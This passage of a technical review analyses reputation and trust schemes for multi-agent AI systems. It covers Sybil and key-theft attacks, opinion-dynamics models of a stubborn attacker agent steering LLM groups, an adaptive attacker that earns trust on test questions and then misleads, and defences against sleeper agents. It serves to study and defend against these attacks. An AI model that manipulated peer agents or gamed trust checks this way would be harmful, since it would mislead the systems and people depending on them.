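| Coder after the attack | 1 | 7 | 0.333 |
| Each of the five Sybils | 1 | 5 | 0.333 |

All five Sybils now outrank the honest searcher, and the coder could add more. This is the weakness of maximum flow that Stannat and colleagues identified, and the partner count makes it worse. The value of 0.333 is also the highest any non-seed agent can reach, because the formula caps $F$ at 1 and then divides it by 3. Iftode describes the 3 as the number of independent paths needed for full credit, but that does not fit a quantity capped at 1.

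The draft allows MeritRank's random walks as an alternative to maximum flow. It defines an agent's score as how frequently the walks visit it, but does not specify whether a walk that visits the same agent twice counts once or twice. Counting it once gives a personalised hitting-time score, which the coder cannot raise. Counting it twice gives a score that behaves like personalised PageRank, which the coder can again raise using the loop with one Sybil. The draft also omits MeritRank's reduction for agents that depend on a single connection.

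Under a separate rule, an agent that delegates authority splits its trust equally among its delegates, so ten delegates get a tenth each. This prevents an attacker from multiplying trust by delegating, but the rule does not cover trust gained through ordinary dealings, which is how the Sybils in the example got theirs.

Iftode acknowledges that a compromised seed would undermine the defence and recommends using several seeds, monitoring them and rotating them. Without seeds, the score is just the integrity of the chain, and an empty chain counts as intact, so a new identity would get a perfect 1.0. The draft reserves this mode for closed systems that have already authenticated every participant. Even with seeds, the gate may be easy to pass. In the recommended setup, a program running beside each agent handles the records automatically. If a seed's program signs an agreement with any stranger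 whose request it answers, that stranger gets an edge from the seed after one request.

The scheme is most vulnerable to a hijacked agent that does bad work. A completed dealing adds the same weight in both directions whatever its quality, so the graph records which agents have worked together, but not whether one has reason to trust the other. If the hijacked coder delivers ten bad patches to the planner, the weight of the edge from planner to coder rises by 5. The only fraud that drops an agent's score to zero is signing two conflicting records, which the coder has no need to do.

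An attacker who steals the coder's signing key can also make the takeover permanent. The draft lets an agent replace its key by signing the change with both the old key and the new one. The thief can sign with the stolen key and a new key of its own, and the coder's whole history then counts towards the thief's key.

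## How one sender moves the beliefs of a whole network

A hijacked coder can do damage without raising its reputation. Suppose the three agents are discussing whether a new release has a security flaw, and the coder keeps insisting it has none. The planner trusts the coder, so it shifts its view toward the coder's. The searcher has no trust edge to the coder, but it trusts the planner, so it shifts too. Models of opinion dynamics, first developed for groups of people, describe how far such a claim spreads.

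### Repeated averaging

In the simplest model, which the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974, each agent replaces its belief in every round with a weighted average of the beliefs it hears. The weights are its trust in the others:

$$b_i(t+1) = \sum_j c_{ij}\, b_j(t)$$

Let $b_i$ be agent $i$'s probability that the release has a flaw. The planner starts at 0.9, the searcher at 0.6 and the coder at 0. With the trust table from the three-agent network, one round of averaging moves the planner to 0.30, the searcher to 0.90 and the coder to 0.75. After many rounds, all three settle at 0.6.

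That number is a weighted average of the starting beliefs, with weights of 4/9 for the planner, 3/9 for the searcher and 2/9 for the coder. Each weight measures an agent's influence on the outcome and equals its EigenTrust score without seeds. *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (2014) likewise identifies the influence vector with PageRank. An agent is therefore influential if influential agents listen to it, as *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (2025) explains. A newcomer that listens to everybody has no influence if nobody listens to it. The coder's choice of whom to listen to affects its own influence much less. If it moved all its trust from the planner to the searcher, its influence would only fall from 0.222 to 0.2.

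The one important exception is when the coder listens to itself. If it gave its own current belief a weight of 0.5 and split the rest between the other two, its influence would rise to 0.364. If it gave itself a weight of 1, it would have all the influence.

Averaging can work well when no agent has too much influence. In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Golub and Jackson (2010) studied agents that start with independent, noisy estimates of a true value. They proved that everyone in a large society converges to the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential agent shrinks to zero as the society grows.

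### Attachment to a starting view

DeGroot's agents forget where they started. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added a pull back to each agent's starting belief, with a strength $\theta_i$ between 0 and 1:

$$b_i(t+1) = (1-\theta_i)\sum_j c_{ij}\, b_j(t) + \theta_i\, b_i(0)$$

With $\theta_i = 0$ this is DeGroot's model, and with $\theta_i = 1$ the agent never changes its mind. If every agent can reach every other along trust edges and at least one has some stubbornness, the beliefs settle at

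$$b(\infty) = \big(I - (I-\Theta)C\big)^{-1}\Theta\, b(0)$$

where $\Theta$ is the diagonal matrix of the $\theta_i$. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) states this result and its conditions.

If all three agents have a stubbornness of 0.2, the planner ends at 0.63, the searcher at 0.62 and the coder at 0.50, so they no longer agree completely. The planner's final belief is a weighted average of the three starting beliefs, with weights of 0.510, 0.286 and 0.204. EigenTrust produced the same weights with the planner as its seed and a restart probability of 0.2. Stubbornness pulls the planner back to its own starting view just as a restart sends the random walker back to the seed.

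How unevenly stubbornness is spread among the agents matters more than how much of it there is. If the coder has a stubbornness of 0.01 and the other two have none, only the coder's starting belief has any weight in the formula, so everyone eventually believes there is no flaw, although this may take very many rounds.

### One agent that never yields

In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), Abedini, Mavali and colleagues used the Friedkin–Johnsen model to analyse attacks on groups of language-model agents. Their attacker controls one agent, which follows the discussion's format and speaks only in its turn. The attacker cannot rewrite the other agents' instructions or change who talks to whom, so it can influence them only by arguing. In an idw press release, *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026), Abedini gave the example of an open network where agents from several providers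 work together and one provider sets up its agent to steer the joint decision.

Their version of the update has three parts:

$$b_i(t+1) = \gamma_i s_i + (1-\gamma_i)\alpha_i\, b_i(t) + (1-\gamma_i)(1-\alpha_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\, b_j(t)$$

Here $s_i$ is the agent's belief before the discussion, and $\gamma_i$ is its attachment to that belief, called stubbornness. $\alpha_i$ is the weight it gives to its current belief when it hears from others, and $w_{ij}$ is the share of its attention it gives to neighbour $j$, with each agent's shares adding up to 1. A belief can also be a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer to a question.

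The paper's notation table describes $w_{ij}$ as the influence that agent $i$ has on agent $j$, but in the equation it is the influence of $j$ on $i$, because it multiplies $j$'s belief in the update of $i$. A developer who followed the table would try to protect the coder from an attacking planner by lowering the planner's weight on the coder. That would only change how much the planner listens to the coder, and it would have no effect if the planner is stubborn and ignores other agents' beliefs.

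Suppose that no agent has any attachment to its starting belief ($\gamma_i = 0$), and that the attacker never moves ($\alpha = 1$) while everyone else moves at least a little. Abedini and colleagues show, building on Friedkin and Johnsen, that all the agreeable agents end up with the attacker's opinion. The proof is short. Once beliefs have settled, each agreeable agent's belief equals the weighted average of what it hears, so

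$$b = W_a b + w_s b_s \quad\Longrightarrow\quad b = (I-W_a)^{-1} w_s\, b_s$$

$W_a$ contains the agreeable agents' trust in one another, $w_s$ is the column of their trust in the attacker, and $b_s$ is the attacker's belief. Each agent's weights sum to 1, so $W_a\mathbf{1} + w_s = \mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Rearranging gives $(I-W_a)^{-1}w_s = \mathbf{1}$, so every agreeable agent's belief equals $b_s$.

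The inverse exists if each agreeable agent has a chain of trust edges leading to the attacker. A subgroup whose members listen only to one another would not be influenced. For everyone else, the size of the trust weights affects only how fast they move to the attacker's view. Suppose the honest agents in a fully connected group share one view and have $\alpha = 0.5$. If they give the attacker a weight of 0.2, the gap between their view and the attacker's shrinks by 10% per round, so ten rounds close 65% of it. With a weight of 0.01, ten rounds close only 5%. A low trust weight can therefore be good protection when the discussion has a deadline, even though the theorem predicts that the attacker's view eventually prevails completely.

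### Hub, full group and leaf

Real agents usually keep some attachment to their own view. Abedini and colleagues combine the two kinds of resistance into one number, an agent's susceptibility to its peers:

$$\psi = \frac{(1-\gamma)(1-\alpha)}{1-(1-\gamma)\alpha}$$

Once an agent's belief settles, it equals $(1-\psi)$ times its starting belief plus $\psi$ times the average of what it hears. For example, $\gamma = 1/3$ and $\alpha = 1/2$ give $\psi = 0.5$. If $\gamma$ is zero, $\psi$ is 1 for any $\alpha$ below 1, so the starting belief has no effect on where the agent settles. Telling an agent to change its mind slowly therefore only delays the attacker unless the agent also keeps giving weight to its starting belief.

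They then calculate the attacker's share of the outcome, which is the weight of its opinion in the average final belief of all $N$ agents. The attacker is wholly stubborn, and $w_a$ is the trust weight that honest agents connected to several others give it. In a star network, one hub exchanges messages with every other agent, and the others (the leaves) hear only from the hub. The shares are

$$r_{\text{hub}} = \frac{1+(N-1)\psi}{N}$$

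$$r_{\text{full}} = \frac{1+(N-1)\psi x}{N}, \qquad x = \frac{w_a}{1-(1-w_a)\psi}$$

$$r_{\text{leaf}} = \frac{1+h+(N-2)\psi h}{N}, \qquad h = \frac{w_a\psi}{1-(1-w_a)\psi^2}$$

Here $x$ is the attacker's share of what each honest agent hears in a fully connected group, and $h$ is the attacker's share of an honest hub's belief.

Suppose a network has six agents, a susceptibility of 0.5 and an attacker weight of 0.2, which is the weight an agent would give each peer if it trusted its five peers equally.

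If the attacker is the hub, each of the five leaves ends up halfway between its own starting view and the attacker's. Averaged over all six agents, the attacker's share is $(1 + 5 \times 0.5)/6 = 0.583$.

In a fully connected group, the honest agents also hear one another. If $x$ is the attacker's share of what each honest agent hears, the attacker supplies 0.2 directly, and the other 0.8 comes from honest agents who have each absorbed half of $x$. So $x = 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5x$, which gives $x = 1/3$. Each honest agent takes on half of that, or $1/6$, and the attacker's share of the whole group is $(1 + 5/6)/6 = 0.306$.

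An attacker at a leaf can influence the other leaves only through an honest hub. The attacker's share of the hub's belief, $h$, is 0.125 by the same reasoning, and its share of each of the four honest leaves' beliefs is half that, 0.0625. Averaged over the six agents, the attacker's share is $(1 + 0.125 + 4 \times 0.0625)/6 = 0.229$.

| Attacker's position | Share with $w_a = 0.2$ | Share with $w_a = 0.05$ |
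|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| Fully connected | 0.306 | 0.206 |
| Leaf | 0.229 | 0.183 |

Each of these shares includes 1/6 (0.167) from the attacker's own belief. Lowering the attacker's trust weight to 0.05 therefore removes most of its influence on the others in a full group or when the attacker is at a leaf.

A leaf's low opinion of a hub does not protect it from the hub's influence, and $w_a$ does not appear in the formula. The leaf hears only from the hub, and its weights must add up to 1, so the hub gets all of its trust. The scaled trust table has the same drawback. In the model, a leaf can protect itself only by becoming less susceptible or by getting a second source.

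Abedini and colleagues also calculate when the attacker's share exceeds one half. With six agents, a hub attacker needs a susceptibility above 0.4. In a fully connected group with a susceptibility of 0.5, the attacker needs a trust weight above 0.67. An attacker at a leaf would need a weight of 1.5, which is impossible. Adding honest agents does not remove a hub attacker's advantage. If all agents trust their peers equally, the share of an attacker in a fully connected group or at a leaf falls towards zero as the network grows, but a hub attacker's share never falls below $\psi$.

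Stubbornness helps agents resist a misleading sender, but it can also make agreement harder. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) reports that less stubborn language models reach consensus more often. But agents that yield too easily can go wrong even without an attacker. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), small distortions in how models passed on opinions built up into a confidently wrong consensus among pliable agents, while agents anchored to their starting view drifted much less.

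### Discussions among language models

To test the theory, Abedini and colleagues had groups of four to eight agents discuss multiple-choice questions for ten rounds. They used six models: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-235B, MiniMax-M2.5 and Ministral-3-14B. One hundred questions came from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, and 100 came from ToolBench, where agents had to pick the right software tool by its name. In each round, every agent gave its reasoning, an answer and a probability for each option. The attacker received a random wrong answer and instructions to defend it as its own view.

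In one discussion about which tool could send a text message, all five honest agents first chose the correct one, SMS_v2. The attacker, at a leaf node, argued that the obvious name was a trap and that the real messaging tool was "petFood". The hub switched after one round, the other four honest agents switched in the next, and none of them switched back.

The researchers fitted the equations' parameters to the probabilities that the agents had reported. The agents did not use the equations themselves. The fitted equations explained between 85% and 98% of the variation, depending on the model and the task. When the researchers fitted them only to data up to round 7 and used them to predict rounds 8 to 10, the equations explained between 77% and 97%.

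These figures are less impressive than they look, for two reasons. First, discussions usually settled in fewer than ten rounds, so a forecast of no change after round 7 might also have done well. Second, highly agreeable agents were prompted to shift their belief by 70–80% when a peer gave reasons, and moderately agreeable ones by 30–40% when a peer exposed a real gap in their argument. Agents that follow such rules will behave much like the equation.

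The attacks themselves are better evidence. The researchers took the questions that all the honest agents answered correctly when there was no attacker, and counted how often an honest agent that began with the right answer ended with a wrong one. In groups of six, the average was 65% with the attacker at the hub, 33% in a full group and 24% with the attacker at a leaf. The order matches the theory. (The similarity to 0.583, 0.306 and 0.229 is a coincidence, because those numbers are shares of an average belief for one choice of parameters.)

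Some of the detailed results contradict the theory's prediction that a more susceptible group is always easier to capture. In full groups of GPT-5 mini agents working on ToolBench, the attacker flipped 1–2% of answers when the others were highly agreeable and 17–28% when they were moderately agreeable. Perhaps the highly agreeable agents deferred to their four honest peers, who were right. A linear model cannot represent agents that simply side with the majority, because it gives a majority no more influence than the sum of its members' weights.

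#### The starting view or the model's own view?

Other researchers have found that language models fit these equations poorly. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) report that agents usually reached consensus, at a speed that depended on the network much as DeGroot's model predicts. But the opinion they settled on did not match the predicted weighted average. It depended mostly on the topic and the language model's biases, and hardly at all on the starting opinions.

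Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, measured this by adding a fixed opinion $m$ to the model, towards which all agents drift with a weight of $\lambda_m$:

$$b_i(t+1) = (1-\lambda_0-\lambda_m)\sum_j w_{ij}\, b_j(t) + \lambda_0\, b_i(0) + \lambda_m\, m$$

The sum here includes the agent's own current opinion.

Groups of 30 agents running Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 3 started with assigned opinions on climate change, vaccines and gun control. The weight $\lambda_0$ on the starting opinion never exceeded 0.04, and the Friedkin–Johnsen model did no better than DeGroot's. Including the fixed opinion reduced the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%. The weight on neighbours ranged from 0.004 to 0.17, so in some groups the agents barely influenced one another.

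The two sets of results can be reconciled because the experiments by Abedini and colleagues could not distinguish a pull towards an agent's starting view from a pull towards the model's own view. Each honest agent formed its own first answer, so the two views were the same. Probine and colleagues separated them by assigning the starting opinions, and found a pull towards the model's own view. If this also holds for work tasks, a developer cannot count on an agent to hold a position just because its prompt assigns it one, and an attacker would have an easier time arguing for something the model already tends to believe. However, the pull may be different for answers that an agent can check than for opinions on gun control.

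### Trust scores as a defence

Abedini and colleagues also tested whether lower trust in the attacker would protect the group. The system's central owner gives the agents some questions whose answers it knows and marks each agent's first answer, before the discussion starts. It then adds a trust score between 0 and 1 to every message from that agent. The receivers are prompted to rank their peers by trust and follow the most trusted ones, even against a majority.

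The experiments used three ways of setting trust scores. In the warm-up version, the agents answer ten test questions and the owner sets each agent's score to the square of its accuracy, so an agent that gets 80% right receives 0.64. The scores then stay fixed. In the sparse version, every agent starts at 0.5 and the owner updates the scores on a random 20% of the real questions. The third version starts with a warm-up and continues with sparse updates.

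An adaptive attacker answers the warm-up questions correctly and then attacks. The table shows the share of right answers that the attacker turned into wrong ones, averaged over the three network layouts and both tasks.

| Attacker and defence | Ministral-3-14B | Qwen3-235B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS-120B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no defence | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
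| Ordinary, sparse | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary, warm-up | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Adaptive, warm-up | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| Adaptive, warm-up and sparse | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Against an ordinary attacker, the warm-up worked for all five models, while sparse updates worked for four but made MiniMax-M2.5 more vulnerable. Abedini and colleagues nevertheless write that the defences helped every model.

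The warm-up seems to have worked against hub attackers too, although the theory rules this out. In the main experiment, with the same agent settings, a hub attacker flipped about 39% of GPT-5 mini's answers. With the warm-up, the average over the three layouts was 0.02, so the rate at the hub was at most about 8%. Language models can evidently discount their only source and rely on their own view, whereas in the equation they must give that source their full attention.

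Using a fixed warm-up score against the adaptive attacker was far worse than using no defence. The attacker earned a perfect score of 1, higher than honest agents that had made mistakes, and all agents were then prompted to follow it. The share of GPT-OSS-120B's answers that flipped rose from 9% to 95%.

Continued updates repaired much of this damage, but only Ministral-3-14B and Qwen3-235B ended up better off than with no defence against an ordinary attacker. Part of the reason is that the updates are slow. The owner smooths each correction to avoid overreacting to one mistake:

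$$\tilde e_{\text{new}} = 0.8\,\tilde e_{\text{old}} + 0.2\,(\text{result} - W), \qquad W_{\text{new}} = W + 0.4\,\tilde e_{\text{new}}$$

$W$ is the trust score, and the result is 1 for a right first answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an attacker starts with a score of 1 and is then always wrong, its score falls to 0.92, 0.78, 0.61 and 0.42 over the first four updates. Only one question in five triggers an update, so the score takes about 20 questions to fall below 0.5.

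The defence also needs someone who owns the system, sees every agent's first answer and has a supply of questions with known answers that the attacker cannot tell from the others. That is hard to arrange in an open network of agents from different providers, which is the setting that concerns Abedini and colleagues. They acknowledge that a central owner changes their threat model. Many real tasks also have no answer key. And because the owner marks only first answers, an attacker could answer correctly at first, keep its full score and argue for the wrong answer in the next round. Abedini and colleagues did not test this attack, but they warn about one that targets only particular decisions outside the test questions.

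The warm-up gives an agent the same score with every receiver, so the score is global rather than a measure of directed trust. The warm-up also works only if receivers act on the numbers in their prompts. Later experiments have measured how much agents in a chain discount the messages they receive.

### Learning about agents that only receive

Without a central owner, agents have to find out for themselves whom to trust. On a directed network, an agent has the most trouble judging those that receive its messages but send none back. Suppose the planner sends customer records to an archiving agent that never replies. The archiver could leak the records, but the planner has received nothing it could use to judge the archiver. If the archiver sends messages to the coder, the coder can judge it and tell the planner.

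Akgün, Gil and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Trust Over Directed Graphs in Multiagent Systems*, turned this idea into a protocol with a proof. Whenever agent $j$ sends a message to agent $i$, agent $i$ also gets a noisy signal $\alpha_{ij}(t)$ between 0 and 1 about whether $j$ is trustworthy. Agent $i$ adds up how far the signals lie above or below one half:

$$\beta_{ij}(t) = \sum_{k=0}^{t}\left(\alpha_{ij}(k) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

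It trusts $j$ as long as the total is not negative. In every round, each agent also sends its receivers a list of its opinions about everyone. Agent $i$'s opinion of agent $q$ is

$$o_{iq}(t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } q \text{ sends to } i \text{ and } \beta_{iq}(t) \ge 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } q \text{ sends to } i \text{ and } \beta_{iq}(t) < 0 \\ \text{average of } o_{jq}(t-1) \text{ over trusted senders } j & \text{if } q \text{ does not send to } i \end{cases}$$

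An opinion of at least 0.5 counts as trust. An agent relies on its own evidence whenever it has any, and asks others only about agents it cannot observe.

The proof assumes that messages can travel from any honest agent to any other through honest agents alone, and that every malicious agent sends messages to at least one honest agent. It also assumes that the signals are independent of each other, and that they average above one half for honest senders and below one half for malicious ones, with averages that stay constant over time. There can be any number of malicious agents, and they can report any opinions.

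Under these assumptions, Akgün and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, there comes a time after which every honest agent classifies every other agent correctly. The noise in the signals averages out, so each honest agent eventually identifies the malicious agents that send to it and stops listening to them. From then on, the honest agents that observe $q$ directly hold the correct opinion of it and never change it. The others keep averaging, and their errors $\Delta$ follow

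$$\Delta(t) = W\,\Delta(t-1)$$

where $W$ contains the weights that these agents give one another. An agent that hears from a direct observer gives part of its weight to someone with no error, so its row of $W$ adds up to less than 1. Every other agent is connected to such an agent through a chain, and the errors shrink to zero. This is the same mathematics as in the takeover by one stubborn agent, except that here the agents that never yield are right.

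Akgün and colleagues simulated networks with 20, 40 and 80 honest agents and one and a half times as many malicious ones, which always reported the opposite of the truth. The signals were weak, averaging 0.55 for honest senders and 0.45 for malicious ones. The honest agents took longest to classify everyone correctly when they formed a ring, needing 66, 109 and 192 rounds respectively. In randomly connected networks they needed 49, 64 and 76. In 500 further runs of each layout, with 40 honest and 60 malicious agents, the honest agents always succeeded.

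Honest agents can also misjudge an attacker that none of them observes. In an experiment with two honest and two malicious agents, one malicious agent sent nothing to either honest agent, and the other vouched for it early on. The honest agents soon stopped trusting the agent that had vouched, but they kept the false opinion it had given them because they had no evidence against it. They misjudged the hidden attacker in all ten trials.

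The trust signals are the main obstacle to using this protocol for language-model agents. Akgün and colleagues have in mind physical evidence that does not depend on what the message claims, such as properties of a robot's wireless signal. A software agent would need a substitute, perhaps tests of the code it receives.

A hijacking also violates the assumption of constant averages. Old evidence never loses weight in the total $\beta$, so it has the same weakness as the Beta model without decay. With the signals from the simulations, a hijacked coder would keep the planner's trust for about as many messages as it had sent before the attack.

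## Simulated tests of reputation schemes for AI agents

Researchers who simulate a network program both the honest and the hostile agents, so they can count exactly how often a reputation scheme misjudges them. The evidence for several schemes proposed for AI agents in 2026 comes from such simulations. Most of these schemes extend either the Beta model, which estimates reliability from good and bad results, or EigenTrust, which passes reputation along a graph.

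### A separate reputation for each topic

In *TrustFlow*, the direction of an agent's reputation vector represents its expertise, and the length represents how much reputation it has. These vectors share a space with text embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a language model places texts on similar topics close together. When agent $i$ calls on agent $j$, some of $i$'s reputation passes to $j$:

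$$R_j^{\text{new}} = \alpha \sum_i w_{ij}\, f(R_i, e_{ij}) + (1-\alpha)\,T_j + C_j$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight of $i$'s calls to $j$, scaled so that each caller's weights sum to 1, and $e_{ij}$ is the embedding of what the call was about. $T_j$ is a base reputation derived from $j$'s published content, and $C_j$ adds outside signals such as web authority. The function $f$ decides how much reputation the topic lets through. The version used in the attack tests passes on only the part of $i$'s reputation that points in the direction of the topic:

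$$f(R, e) = \max(0,\, R \cdot e)\, e$$

Suppose the only topics are coding and law, and the planner's reputation is 0.8 in coding and 0.1 in law. Before weighting, a call about coding passes on 0.8 in coding and nothing in law, while a call about law passes on only 0.1 in law. But a call that mixes the topics, with $e = (0.6, 0.8)$, passes on 0.34 in coding and 0.45 in law, even though the planner's own reputation in law is only 0.1. An agent could therefore gain a reputation in law from a coding expert by attracting requests that involve both topics.

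The test network had 50 agents in 8 fields, with 70 interactions whose text was readable and 612 whose text was not. For the unreadable interactions, the algorithm estimated the topic from the two agents' profiles and reduced their weight to 0.3. The test then ran ten search queries and counted how many of the top five agents for each query worked in the right field.

| Attack | Results in the right field |
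|---|---|
| None | 78% |
| Two finance agents boost each other and send 82 calls to popular agents | 78% |
| Two medical agents boost each other and send calls to four medical agents | 74% |
| A malicious agent passes reputation through a clean agent to a popular one | 78% |
| Five finance agents boost one another in a ring | 80% |

The largest loss in precision, 4 percentage points, is two results out of 50 (ten queries with five results each). Precision also counts a malicious agent as correct if it works in the right field, so it would stay the same if two malicious doctors displaced two honest ones in a medical search. The attackers' ranks are more informative. Two malicious agents that sent 148 calls between them came 39th and 42nd out of 50.

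Even this result depends partly on the choice of attack. Reputation flows from the caller to the agent it calls, so an agent that floods popular agents with calls passes its own reputation to them. The attack through an intermediary has the same flaw. A competent attacker would try to get popular agents to call it, for instance by offering a useful service for a while. Old interactions in *TrustFlow* never lose weight, so such an agent could keep its reputation after it became malicious. Moderators can flag it, and flags cut the scores of two malicious agents by 60–66% in the test, but someone has to identify the agent first.

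### Ratings that expire

Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, present Cairn, a shared database of ratings. An agent looks up a tool, a data source or another agent before using it, and afterwards submits a rating between 0 and 1 with its reasons. Cairn uses the Beta model with decay, but evidence fades with time rather than with the number of jobs, losing half its weight every three days. It then pulls scores with little evidence towards 0.5:

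$$c = \frac{n}{n+k}, \qquad \text{score} = c\,\mu + (1-c)\,\tfrac{1}{2}$$

$\mu$ is the Beta estimate, $n$ is the amount of evidence that has not yet decayed, and $c$ is the confidence. The constant $k$ is normally 3. A single rating of zero lowers a new agent's score only from 0.5 to 0.458.

In the simulations, agents repeatedly chose a peer, gave it a job and rated the result. Chard and colleagues programmed six kinds of behaviour and averaged the results over 100 random runs.

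| Behaviour | Work | Ratings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Always right | Truthful | Baseline |
| Faulty | Right with a fixed probability | Truthful | Score within 0.017 of true accuracy on average |
| Persistent liar | Always wrong | Truthful | Caught if low-rated agents still get some work |
| Slanderer | Always wrong | Zero for everyone | Little harm to honest agents while slanderers are a minority |
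| Colluder | Right only for accomplices | Top marks for accomplices, zero for others | Caught while colluders are a minority |
| Camouflaged | Right at first, then always wrong | Truthful | 95% caught within the run |

The deviation of 0.017 can hold only for agents with many recent ratings, because the formula pulls other agents' scores towards 0.5. In the simulations, which used $k = 5$, an agent that is right 90% of the time would score about 0.72 after ten fresh ratings.

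Slander had almost no effect on honest agents' standing until the slanderers approached half of the raters, and then the system flagged nearly all honest agents as bad.

How agents chose their partners mattered just as much. Chard and colleagues measured detection of persistent liars by the F1 score, which is 1 if the system catches every liar and accuses nobody else. It was 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.94 when they chose in proportion to score. It fell to 0.07 when they used only partners with a score of at least 0.5 and a confidence of at least 0.2, because agents gave suspected liars no work and so never gathered enough evidence to identify them. Missing these liars matters less than the low F1 score suggests, since a liar that gets no work does no harm. The bigger drawback of a strict filter is probably that it excludes honest newcomers, which start with a confidence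 of zero.

When ratings expire, a flagged agent gets another chance, whether or not it deserves one. Suppose the hijacked coder has 20 fresh ratings of zero, for a score of 0.10 with $k = 3$. If everyone then avoids it, its score rises to 0.37 after nine days and 0.49 after eighteen, almost the same as a stranger's. In the simulations, agents that chose partners in proportion to score began using such an agent again, suffered more failures and flagged it again. A longer half-life would make this happen less often, but it would also slow the recovery of a repaired agent's score.

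Warnings are also harder to find than recommendations. Cairn lets an agent search for tools by describing its task. In a test on 933 real ratings of 218 tools and data sources, the search put the right one among the first five results 65% of the time. It did so 34% of the time for tools and sources with mostly negative ratings, and 72% of the time for the rest. An agent whose search finds no complaints should therefore look the tool up by name before relying on it.

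### Penalties for vouching

In these schemes, the planner loses nothing by recommending an agent that turns out to be malicious. Wu and Konstantinidis (2026), in *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation*, change this with a scheme called RepuLink. It keeps one graph of endorsements and another of feedback from actual dealings. Reputation flows forwards along both, as in EigenTrust, while blame and credit flow backwards along endorsements. The penalty for each agent is

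$$\pi = \gamma E s + \gamma^2 E^2 s + \gamma^3 E^3 s + \dots, \qquad s_j = 1 - e^{-\beta N_j}$$

$E_{ij}$ is the share of agent $i$'s endorsements that goes to $j$, and $N_j$ is the total negative feedback about $j$. The constant $\beta$ sets how quickly complaints raise the penalty, and $\gamma$, which is below 1, reduces the penalty at each step back along the chain of endorsements. Suppose the planner has endorsed only the coder, the coder has endorsed only a testing agent, and the tester does so much damage that its $s$ is close to 1. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the coder's penalty is about 0.5 and the planner's is about 0.25. A matching formula calculates rewards from positive feedback. The scheme subtracts the penalties from the agents' reputations, adds the rewards and rescales all reputations to sum to 1.

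A newcomer starts with reputation from its endorsers:

$$R_j = (1-\alpha)\sum_i E_{ij} R_i$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight the scheme gives to dealings as opposed to endorsements. If the planner has a reputation of 0.4, gives half of its endorsements to a newcomer and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the newcomer starts at 0.1 before rescaling. A newcomer without endorsers starts at zero.

Honest recommenders lose reputation when agents they endorsed misbehave. Wu and Konstantinidis simulated seven agents over 30 rounds, including three that behaved equally well, each receiving positive ratings 60% of the time. One of the three had endorsed a well-behaved agent and finished at about 0.87, while another had endorsed a misbehaving agent and finished at about 0.60. The plotted values are on a square-root scale, so the first probably had about twice the reputation of the second. The formula cannot distinguish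 a recommender that an attacker deceived from one that helped the attacker, so a planner that vouched for the coder long before the hijacking would receive the same penalty.

In this experiment, endorsers could not withdraw their endorsements. The full scheme automatically weakens an endorsement when the endorsed agent receives complaints, which should limit the damage.

An attacker could also cause the penalty deliberately. As printed, $N_j$ adds up all complaints without weighting them by the complainer's reputation, so Sybil identities could get the planner penalized by complaining about the coder it endorsed. The reward has the same weakness, since a compromised agent could endorse one Sybil and have others praise it.

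Another problem is that the formulas use totals instead of rates, so endorsing a good agent and endorsing a bad one eventually have almost the same effect. For an agent that has endorsed only one other, the direct reward minus the direct penalty is $\gamma(e^{-\beta N} - e^{-\lambda P})$, where $P$ is the endorsed agent's total positive feedback and $\lambda$ plays the same role for rewards as $\beta$ does for penalties. If $\beta = \lambda = 0.01$ and the endorsed agent has 950 points of positive feedback and 50 of negative, the bracket is 0.61. After ten times as much feedback in the same proportions, it is only 0.007. For an endorsed agent with the opposite record, it goes from −0.61 to −0.007.

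RepuLink ranked users of two Bitcoin exchanges better than five other algorithms did, but these tests show little about the backward penalties. On Bitcoin OTC, it ranked a high-reputation user above a low-reputation one 83% of the time using dealings alone, against 75% for the best alternative. With endorsements, the figures were 81% and 73%. The lead was just as large without endorsements, when the penalties presumably had no links to follow. The exchanges recorded no endorsements, so the researchers took them from Epinions, matching accounts by user identity. It is hard to see how this could link the same people across the sites. The "true" reputations also came from users' ratings and endorsements, so they measured popularity with other users rather than honesty. Wu and Konstantinidis leave resistance to attacks for future work.

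### Agents that turn after earning trust

*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence against sleeper agents, which behave well until a trigger activates them. The agents were real language models writing code in teams, but the researchers scripted the attacks. A small model screens every instruction, and a jury of other agents votes on the suspicious ones. Votes from more trusted jurors count more. Each agent's trust follows a Beta model in which a bad result counts much more than a good one. If an agent's trust falls below 0.3, the system disconnects it and starts a copy with an empty memory.

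Across four agent frameworks and five models, the defence blocked an average of 92.4% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.2% of harmless tasks. Disconnecting agents at the first offence blocked slightly more attacks, 94.8%, but cut the share of ordinary tasks the team completed from 85.4% to 66.5%. The defence still blocked about 80% of attacks with the trust history switched off, so most of the protection came from the screening and the jury.

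The system can be slow to remove a compromised agent. In one run of 100 turns, an attack on turn 7 lowered the coder's trust, but the system did not remove the coder until turn 69. The replacement copy returned to a trust of about 0.95 almost immediately. If a poisoned web page had compromised the original and the copy read the same page, the copy would be compromised too, but with a clean record. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the defence assumes most jurors are honest.

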